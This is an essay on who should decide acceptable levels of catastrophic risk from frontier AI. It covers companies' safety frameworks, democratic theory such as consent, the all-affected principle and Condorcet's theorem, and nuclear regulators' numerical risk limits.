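# Democratic decisions about AI use and acceptable risk, and whether they can prevent catastrophe

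## What has to be decided about AI, and who decides it now

Democratic control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that the people who live with the technology should decide, as equals, what to use it for, how fast to develop it and how much danger to accept. The idea matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a model that helps a laboratory design a medicine may also help someone design a pathogen. Some researchers also fear that people could lose control of AI systems that act on their own. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. Existential risk is the chance of extinction or of a permanent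 loss of humanity's prospects.

### Use, pace and risk

Of the decisions about AI, choosing its permitted uses is the most like ordinary lawmaking. A legislature might allow AI systems to advise doctors and forbid them to run political persuasion campaigns, and it could revise either rule after seeing the results. Companies set the pace of development when they start or postpone training a larger model, and a law on uses need not address this. Another decision is how much risk to accept. A risk tolerance is the level of risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm, that a society or organisation is willing to bear, such as a certain number of chances in a million per year of an accident that kills a thousand people.

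These decisions are partly independent. A country could ban autonomous weapons and let companies train models as fast as they liked, and a developer that moved slowly might still release something dangerous. But a risk tolerance limits pace if developers keep to it, because they have to wait when a new model would exceed the tolerance and the safeguards are not ready.

Companies have mostly avoided stating how much risk they will tolerate. Instead, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger set safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for instance, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Whether a model has reached a threshold is a technical question, but where to set the threshold and how good the safeguards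 must be depend on how much remaining risk is acceptable. So a company that sets a capability threshold has made a judgment about acceptable risk, even if it has not stated it.

### Four meanings of "democratic"

The phrase "democratic AI" has at least four meanings. Often it means only that anyone can use or download a capable model. It can also mean control by an elected government, through statutes and the agencies that apply them. It can mean a direct public vote, as in a referendum. And it can mean deliberation by ordinary citizens, usually in a citizens' assembly, a group of residents who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lot (sortition), usually adjusting the selection so that the group matches the population on age, sex, education and similar traits.

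Wide access to AI is different from democratic control over it, because being able to use a model gives a person no say over whether the company should have built it, or over the risk that other users pose. There is still a serious argument for wide access, since spreading AI among many people may well keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, calling a process democratic when it has "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage", a phrase taken from the philosophers Christiano and Bajaj. Elections, referendums and citizens' assemblies can all meet that test, but letting people download a model for free does not. Democratic control therefore means control through voting, representation or random selection.

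Who decides still varies a good deal. An elected government may hand the question to an agency of experts. If those experts do not answer directly to voters, the result is technocracy, even if a parliament set up the agency. In a referendum everyone can vote, but most voters have little reason to study the question. In an assembly a few people get time to study it, but they must then persuade everyone else to accept their conclusions. Ovadya and colleagues draw mainly on assemblies, partly because these can serve a jurisdiction of any size and work alongside existing institutions.

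### Who sets the level of risk today

For now, AI developers make most of these decisions. After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which explain how they manage catastrophic risk. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks as they stood in October 2025. The researchers work with SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

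They took 65 criteria from risk-management standards in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They marked each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave lower marks for vague promises. One researcher did the initial marking for the first three headings and another did it for governance. Two more then checked the marks for consistency.

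On risk tolerance, Stelling and colleagues checked whether the company clearly stated, at least in words, the maximum risk it would accept in each domain. They gave separate marks for attaching probabilities to that maximum and for a fully numerical tolerance that multiplies severity by probability. On consultation, they looked for a structured process for seeking public input on the tolerance, and for conditions under which the company must take input from regulators. The marks below come from the revised text.

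| Developer | Overall score | Tolerance stated in words | Tolerance includes probabilities | Consultation of public or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
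| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All twelve companies scored zero for a fully numerical risk tolerance. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI sets a threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but sets none for loss of control. Only Google DeepMind scored above zero on consultation. It received 10% for referring to research and information from industry forums, which is not the same as consulting the public.

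Parts of the study are open to question. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, not conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. They based their criteria on an earlier paper by one of the team, and they call the benchmark aspirational. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. I don't think these problems much weaken the finding on consultation, because checking whether a framework includes a public process doesn't require fine judgements of degree, and a company could hardly consult the public in secret.

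Consultation counts for just under 0.9% of the total grade. Risk analysis makes up 25% of the total, setting a risk tolerance 35% of that section, the process of setting it 20% of the tolerance score, and consultation half of the process score (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.50). A company could leave the public out and still get a high overall grade, so a high grade would be poor evidence of democratic control.

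Lawmakers have begun to rely on these frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish one and fines them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. The developer still writes the framework and sets any risk tolerance it contains.

Companies have consulted the public on other questions about AI. Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic used one of the clauses in training a deployed model. The experiment covered how an AI system should behave, which is part of the decision about uses, but not how much catastrophic risk to run.

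### Two decisions of 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. One executive's reason, given to TIME magazine and reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

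Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account in its announcement. Its models had come close to some thresholds, and no one could tell whether they had passed them. For example, quick tests of biological knowledge no longer supported a strong claim that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either. Governments, it said, had moved slowly, and one firm might be unable to provide some of the safeguards the company had foreseen for stronger models. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls one standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

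The argument about competitors matters most for democratic control. Anthropic reasons in the policy that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This argument has force, but it also implies that no single company can settle how much risk the world runs, which counts against leaving the question to companies. Anthropic partly concedes this, since it thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

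Part of the pledge survives in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic will delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to catch up if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

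Anthropic judges whether any of these conditions holds. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The company issued five versions between February and July, some with only small changes. It also publishes risk reports that explain whether it believes the risks of its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world", so one company is judging how much risk the whole world should bear.

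OpenAI's framework has capability thresholds called High and Critical. Stelling and colleagues credited the company with a commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level if its safeguards fell short. On 1 September 2026, in a post titled *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, and Axios reported that it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. That restriction may have been a good one, but OpenAI decided for itself that the model needed it and that the release could go ahead with it in place.

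### Calls from inside the industry

Some of the people who make these decisions say they should not make them alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees in the industry, also called for others to share the decision.

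In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on choices by the people who build it and by "the societies that govern it", and is not a fixed chance. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports that Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model, from November to January, to strengthen the company's safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the move. He also proposed legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI), and measures to control the pace of development. Under his proposal, regulators could block a commercial release, or even internal training,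 if they found the risk unacceptable.

The delay is again a company's own decision about pace. Legislation would be different because elected representatives would have to pass it. But someone would still have to define "unacceptable", and none of the five principles, as Mathur reports them, gives the public a role in setting that standard. Regulators might set it well, but unless a legislature told them what level of risk to allow, the decision would have moved from companies to unelected experts.

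Critics also question how much outside control Anthropic wants. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post of October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz relays complaints from one of them, Nathan Calvin, including one about a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. On Calvin's reading, the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block the development or deployment of an AI system. Amodei replied with a list of steps Anthropic had taken, including delaying a model called Mythos and supporting export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by taking them. The November proposals seem to go further than the draft, at least as Calvin describes it.

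If developers doubt that they should decide alone, the public is one group that could join or replace them. Andrew Critch, an existential risk researcher, writes in his post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that he is "bullish" on democratic processes for deciding how people should use AI and how much risk is acceptable. People might favor such processes because they are fair or because they lead to good results, but a public could decide fairly and still accept a risk that destroys it. Would public decisions be legitimate, meaning that even people who disagree with them have reason to accept them? And would they lower the chance of catastrophe?

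## Why the public should decide, and the case against

There are two main arguments for letting the public decide about AI. The first concerns legitimacy, since developers expose people to a risk without their consent. The second is that large and varied groups may reach better decisions than small ones.

### The argument from consent

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Developing frontier AI imposes some risk of catastrophe on everyone.
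2. People who bear a serious risk that others create have a claim to a say in whether to run it.
3. How much risk to accept for how much benefit is a question of values, which expertise cannot settle.
4. So everyone has a claim to a say in how much AI risk to accept, and experts cannot satisfy that claim by deciding on everyone's behalf.

The claim that everyone bears some risk doesn't depend on the risk being high. Someone who sees no chance of disaster will reject the claim, but the leading developers can hardly do so, because they publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

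People exposed to a risk can claim a share in making the rules about it, but not a veto. A driver puts pedestrians at risk without asking each of them, and few people think this wrong in itself, but pedestrians do have a say in the speed limit through the legislature that sets it. Individual vetoes would be unworkable anyway, since one person could block a technology and another could block the ban on it. "Consent" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the argument, because people who lose a vote on AI risk haven't consented to the outcome. But they had the same share in the decision as everyone else, which gives them a reason to accept it that they would lack if a company's board had decided.

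*AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023), an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. A few people at very few companies are choosing to build AGI, and public debate has mostly been about what guardrails to put around it. Lazar and Pascal want democracies to decide first whether to build it at all. They think a refusal could work, and cite human cloning as an example of a technology that societies have slowed or stopped.

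This is a strong demand, since most technologies are built without a public vote and regulated afterwards, if at all. Lazar and Pascal treat AGI differently because they think it could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that the chance to decide may not last. Even a safe and obedient AGI would probably be better than people at many tasks of government. Schools, firms and public agencies would then have a strong incentive to hand those tasks over, and might eventually let the system set their priorities too. If the public waited to see the results, it might by then have given up the power to act on them. This argument is speculative, but it doesn't depend on AI systems turning against anyone.

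Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites public input still sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. Anthropic's experiment with public principles for its model seems to fit this description, since the company chose what to ask about. Lazar and Pascal expect the billions invested in a developer to determine its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. They therefore favour deeper public oversight and a well-funded public alternative to private development.

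*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the fullest defence of the claim about values. Cremer and Kemp, who then worked at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, point out that people disagree about which futures are dangerous. Transhumanists, who hope technology will take people beyond their biological limits, see slower technological progress as a danger, while others see faster progress as one. More research on AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, yet he recommends research on safe AGI instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that he either believes nobody can stop the technology or wants to have it.

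A critic could reply that facts and values don't separate so neatly. Nobody can say whether a risk is worth taking without some idea of its size, and a public that accepted one chance in a million might refuse one in ten. The natural answer is for experts to estimate the risk and the public to set the limit. Experts would still have a lot of influence, especially while they disagree so widely about AI, but less than developers have now. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI technologists for setting risk tolerances themselves, without democratic deliberation.

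Experts might also be better judges of moral questions, although expertise in machine learning doesn't make someone an expert in ethics. In *Technocracy vs populism*, the pseudonymous writer freedomandutility (2021) takes this possibility seriously and suggests a rough rule. Policymakers should lean towards public opinion when moral and factual uncertainty is high, because it brings in a wider range of moral views. They should lean towards experts when the gap between good and bad options is very large, because mistakes do more harm. Existential risk involves both great uncertainty and very large stakes, so the two parts of the rule conflict there. Cremer and Kemp argue against deferring to moral experts on the simpler grounds that those experts disagree. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results.

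### Who counts as affected

The claim that people who bear a risk should have a say is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) attributes the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), many theorists credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend participation beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in American elections because American politics affected them so much.

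It is hard to identify the people a decision will affect before it is made. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers people whose interests a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. If it covers only actual effects, the right electorate depends on which option wins, which nobody can know until after the vote. Robert Goodin, whose view Fung and Gray summarise, would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

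For most policies that is a serious objection, because the whole world would get to vote on one country's school meals. It matters much less for extinction, which would kill everyone. But people's stakes in AI still differ. Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value, for that person, between the possible outcomes. On that measure, a young person may have more to lose from a disaster than an old one, and a sick person more to gain from faster medical research. Equal votes are justified only if everyone whose stake is above some threshold counts the same. Fung and Gray describe such a threshold, which is much easier to apply than weighted votes.

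OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, but even a fair referendum in the United States would leave out more than nine in ten of the people at risk. Fung and Gray take a similar case from a novel, in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Even if Americans approved, people in countries that suffered worse storms would have a complaint and no democratic way to pursue it.

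Some theorists doubt that giving foreigners a vote is the remedy. Joseph Carens argues that in immigration policy, what a state decides matters more than who takes part in the decision. Applied to AI, this suggests that exposing foreigners to a grave danger could be wrong even if they could all vote and were outvoted. Anna Stilz worries that giving outsiders influence over a community undermines its right to govern itself. Weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a requirement that governments review the effects of their decisions abroad, would partly address her worry.

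*Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and argues that neither equal relations nor fairness explains why being affected by a decision should give anyone a claim to take part in it. The consent argument probably still holds, because it relies only on a narrower claim. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a new rival is affected, but few people think he should have a vote on whether the rival opens. Someone whose neighbour stores explosives has a much better case for a say.

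If decisions affect future people, the all-affected principle seems to demand that they get a vote, which is impossible. Tännsjö replies that large political decisions don't affect people in the distant future in the ordinary sense. Any major policy changes who marries whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have been born without it. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If humanity goes extinct, later generations never exist, so on Tännsjö's view the vote leaves none of them out.

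This preserves the principle, but if later generations have no claim to a say, the consent argument gives no weight to the loss of all of them. Living voters could then legitimately accept a higher risk than they would if they counted that loss. Tännsjö thinks a choice can be morally wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. He concludes that democracy has to serve as a way of finding the right answer to such decisions, and not merely of adding up interests. Today's children are an easier case. They already exist and would live longest with the results, but they cannot vote.

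### The argument from better judgement

The classic reason to expect voters to find the right answer is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that a group must choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each member votes independently with probability *p* of being right. A majority of 101 voters is right when at least 51 of them are, so the chance of a correct decision is

P = Σ C(101, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed over k from 51 to 101,

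where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. If *p* is 0.55, the average number of correct votes is about 55.6, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority goes wrong only if the count falls roughly one standard deviation below its average, which happens about 16% of the time. Other group sizes give these results:

| Number of voters | Majority correct if each is right 55% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 45% of the time |
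|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large group will therefore almost always decide correctly if its members do slightly better than chance, and almost always decide wrongly if they do slightly worse.

The result also depends heavily on voters judging independently. Suppose the 101 voters get their opinions from three newspapers, each right 55% of the time, and no newspaper's readers form a majority. The majority is then right whenever at least two of the newspapers are, which happens 57% of the time. Adding more readers wouldn't help, because there would still be only three independent judgements. Something similar could easily happen with AI, because much of what voters hear about it comes from a few companies. Experts who rely on the same data and theories also share errors, so this objection applies to them as well as to the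 public.

More basically, the theorem applies only to questions that have correct answers. In the consent argument, acceptable risk is a question of values, and if such questions have no correct answers, the theorem doesn't apply to them. It applies more clearly to questions of fact, such as whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, but there is little reason to expect ordinary voters to do better than chance on those. So anyone who uses both arguments has to hold that some levels of risk really are better than others, and that ordinary people have some ability to tell which.

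The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases a different argument on diversity. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which Cremer and Kemp summarise as showing, in theory and in computer simulations, that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. People who think alike tend to get stuck in the same place, while someone who sees the problem differently may find a way past it. Landemore infers that a democracy that includes everyone will, on average, choose better than an oligarchy or a wise few. Cremer and Kemp apply this to existential risk, where the researchers come from a few elite universities and, they think, share many assumptions.

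The philosophers Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that real voters meet the conditions for either result. They cite evidence that voters are systematically mistaken about many political and economic questions, which would put *p* below one half. They add that the correct option is often not on the ballot, and that usually no option deals with existential risk. They also argue that large, varied groups can do better than small expert ones only if the members have a minimum of competence. Diversity helps a group solve a problem when people can build on each other's ideas, which the members of a citizens' assembly can do and millions of separate voters mostly can't. The diversity argument therefore seems to favour assemblies, or a more varied group of experts, over referendums.

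Cremer and Kemp also cite democracies' record of preventing famines and making war less likely. Porter and Gibbons don't deny that today's democracies do better than today's non-democracies, but they note that many scholars credit liberal institutions for this rather than voting itself. And most existing non-democracies are authoritarian, so their failures are weak evidence against a liberal system without equal votes.

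### Should justice require democracy?

Porter and Gibbons develop these doubts into an argument about John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it, including their generation. He called this imagined choice the original position, and argued that the people making it would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one person, one vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care greatly about existential risk, because no generation would want earlier ones to have followed rules that endangered it. So if it is doubtful whether democracy always minimises that risk, the people choosing have a reason not to require democracy.

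One reason to doubt that the public should decide is that most voters are uninformed. This is reasonable of them, since learning about politics takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result, but it gives politicians a reason to offer what uninformed voters want. On AI, Porter and Gibbons think nobody can adequately understand the risk of misalignment without a good grasp of computer science, decision theory and other demanding subjects. Defenders of democracy answer that voters can take cues from parties, experts and the press. But parties pander, the media spread mistakes, and finding a reliable source takes the effort voters were trying to avoid. It may be better to ask voters only how much risk they would accept. They can say what chance of a thousand deaths is too high without knowing how a neural network works, though they need an honest estimate of the actual chance to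 compare with that limit.

Irrationality is harder to deal with, because information doesn't correct it. Holding a false but comforting political belief does a voter almost no harm, and giving it up may lose them friends. A commenter on freedomandutility's post cited a Reuters poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted aggressive action against climate change, but only one in three supported paying an extra $100 a year in tax towards it. Voters might likewise demand very safe AI and all its benefits at once.

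Cremer and Kemp reply that the public tends to err towards caution. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons, and many commentators complain that citizens are too wary of genetically modified crops and nuclear power. If people are similarly cautious about AI, their mistakes will more often deprive them of benefits than cause a catastrophe. However, caution also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a medicine that AI could have found sooner.

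Porter and Gibbons think short-termism may matter most. Politicians who want re-election favour benefits that voters can see soon, and leave the costs to later generations who can't vote them out. People neglect the distant future under any political system, but elections give politicians a further reason to do so. This objection is powerful for asteroids, which may not threaten humanity for millions of years, but weaker for AI if developers are right about their own progress. Lazar and Pascal reported that the people building the most advanced systems expected AGI within two to five years, so a disaster could harm the voters themselves. Even so, a politician may prefer visible growth this year to protection against something that has never happened. Companies facing investors and rivals also have short horizons.

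Porter and Gibbons propose "political experimentalism", which would permit societies to try some non-democratic systems and compare how well they handle complex, long-term problems. Candidates include epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed citizens, and lottocracy, which gives power to citizens chosen by lot. Any such system would have to meet Rawls's other requirements, such as liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and its political inequalities would have to benefit the people with less power. Porter and Gibbons say that existential risk gives the parties a significant but not necessarily decisive reason to drop the requirement of democracy. They don't conclude that experts or companies should rule, or claim to know that democracy does worse than the alternatives.

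Part of this disagreement is about how to define democracy. Porter and Gibbons define it as equal and universal suffrage, so they count rule by lot, one of their own candidates, as non-democratic. But if a process is democratic when people count as equals at an essential stage, then a fair lottery is a form of democratic control. The remaining disagreement is about epistocracy.

Experiments also pose a practical problem. Porter and Gibbons accept that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to learn which system handles it best. Experimenters would have to judge systems by something else, such as how well they plan for the long term, and that could take decades. They would also need to be able to end a failed experiment, but rulers often resist giving up power. Cremer and Kemp describe how emergency powers tend to become permanent. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found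 more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity and size of the disaster.

Porter and Gibbons also consider whether reform could cure democracy's weaknesses. A constitution might protect future generations, for example, with an ombudsman to enforce it. They think this could replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism. They are more hopeful about chambers of randomly selected citizens, who would hear experts and wouldn't face re-election, but they object that these chambers would have mainly advisory powers. Legislators could give them more. Porter and Gibbons also object that a chamber might do better if it screened out the most ignorant and irrational citizens. It might, but whoever wrote the test could also use it to exclude people with unwelcome values. Screening could also remove some of the diversity that Landemore relies on.

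The argument therefore gives little support to the way companies now decide about AI. No society chose that arrangement as an experiment, and nobody has shown that it benefits the people who have no say in it. Porter and Gibbons give a reason not to treat equal votes as required in every possible society. But choosing today between voters, experts and companies requires evidence about how each would perform, and they provide it only for voters.

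### Majorities and individual liberty

Even a well-informed majority might use its power badly. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley distinguishes pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different beliefs share a government, from what he calls homogenizing democracy, in which the majority imposes its idea of the good life on everyone. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque but would probably lose the vote. Masley sees the same danger in demands to stop companies building data centres because "no one is asking for this". About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and he thinks a majority has no right to abolish a product just because it dislikes it.

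Masley makes a similar point about the values of AI models. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, positively than negatively, and Masley is glad that the main chatbots don't reflect that view. He would rather see different communities build their own models than have one model represent the average person.

This is a good argument against public control over every use of AI, but Masley doesn't extend it to catastrophic risk. He says that ordinary people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have access to nuclear weapons, and he worries about AI imposing existential risks that citizens "never signed up for". This distinction is principled. People who dislike chatbots can avoid them, and communities with different values can use different models. But if one group runs a risk of extinction, everyone does, so someone has to choose a single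 level of risk for everyone.

The hard cases are systems, such as frontier AI, that are both a product people want and a danger to others. A majority that dislikes such a product has an incentive to exaggerate its dangers, and Masley thinks opponents of data centres already do this. Courts and constitutional rights can partly protect minorities. It would also help if the public had to set a limit on risk in advance and apply it equally to the technologies it likes.

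## How to state an acceptable level of risk

"Is AI too risky?" is too vague a question for the public to answer usefully, because two people who both say yes may be thinking of different harms or very different chances of disaster. To set a limit that a regulator could apply, people have to name a harm, such as the deaths of at least a million people, and the highest chance of it that they would accept. They also have to choose whose risk to count, over what period, and whether to include all the danger from AI or only what a new model adds. These choices can change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more, so whoever words the question has considerable influence over the result.

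### The limits for British nuclear sites

Nuclear regulators have faced these choices for decades, and Britain's publishes its numbers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts risks into three regions. It treats the highest risks as unacceptable unless there are exceptional circumstances, and the lowest as broadly acceptable, which means that inspectors don't normally press for improvements. Risks in between are tolerable, provided the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable. The July 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* has these boundaries:

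| Yearly risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of one particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of one particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people through radiation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The well-known figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are limits on one person's chance of dying in a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) quotes them "per plant-year", which would be a different limit. If 5,000 people near a plant each ran a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, one of them would die every two years on average. A limit of one death per 10,000 plant-years would be 5,000 times stricter.

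*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. An operator may stop making improvements only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a cost ten times the gain. The duty to make improvements is law, whereas most of the numerical limits are guidance for inspectors. Some old facilities operate above the upper limit because closing them wouldn't remove the hazard.

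The limits go back to a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, on the English coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator at the time, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion. In its response, HSE (1988) judged tolerability, according to ONR, by comparing risks with others that society bears in return for benefits. Officials therefore chose the numbers, with some influence from the public.

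That division of labour is now in dispute. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they would convene an independent expert panel to review the framework, and ONR (2026) intends to update its own version once the panel reports. Moving the decision to ministers would make it more democratic, since voters can remove them, although the panel consists of experts.

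The nuclear limits also don't cover deliberate attacks, which are a major concern for AI. ONR doesn't use numerical risk estimates for security, because the threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" who plans around the defences. It relies instead on the state's assessment of threats, the attractiveness of each target and the possible consequences. A terrorist who uses an AI model to make a pathogen is such an adversary. The nuclear precedent therefore supports numerical limits more strongly for accidents, perhaps including some kinds of loss of control, than for deliberate misuse.

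### One person's risk and everyone's

Suppose that AI has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's yearly risk of death from AI is then 1 in a million, which is right at ONR's lower limit for an individual. But there are about 8.2 billion people, so the expected number of deaths is

8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200 a year.

In almost every year nobody would die, and in one year everyone would.

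A faulty medicine that everyone takes might instead give each person an independent 1-in-a-million chance of death a year. It would also kill 8,200 people a year on average, but the actual number would nearly always be between 7,900 and 8,500. The individual limit treats the two hazards alike.

There is some reason to treat the medicine and the extinction risk alike, since each person faces the same chance of death and each death matters equally. But the medicine leaves billions of survivors, who can notice the deaths and withdraw it. Extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake and prevents every later generation from existing. Even someone who gives no weight to later generations should care about the ability to correct mistakes, because a society that can learn from its accidents will have fewer of them. A limit on individual risk also doesn't depend on how many people a hazard threatens,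 so it would be the same for a village as for the world.

Regulators deal with this by adding a limit on societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is ten times stricter than its limit for the risk to an individual member of the public. But the category has no upper end, so a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction would be treated the same as a 1-in-a-million chance of an accident that killed 100 people. Both would fall in the middle region, where a risk is tolerable if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. ONR set the limit for radiation risks, and no reactor accident could kill everyone.

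Engineers often use a sliding limit instead. On a graph known as an F-N curve, the horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill at least that many people. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, usually of the form

F = C / N^a,

where *C* sets how strict the limit is and *a* sets how quickly it tightens. If *a* is 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which builds in an extra aversion to large disasters.

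ONR draws no such line, but its upper limit for 100 deaths can serve as a starting point. With *a* = 1, *C* is 0.001, and the limit for 8.2 billion deaths is about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Asteroids as large as the one that killed off the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the risk from them alone is already about 80,000 times that limit. No developer could ever show that it had met such a limit. Two reasonable readings of the same nuclear limit thus give limits for extinction that differ by a factor of about 80 million. A public would have to choose its limit for extinction directly, because it can't get one by extending a limit that officials wrote for reactors.

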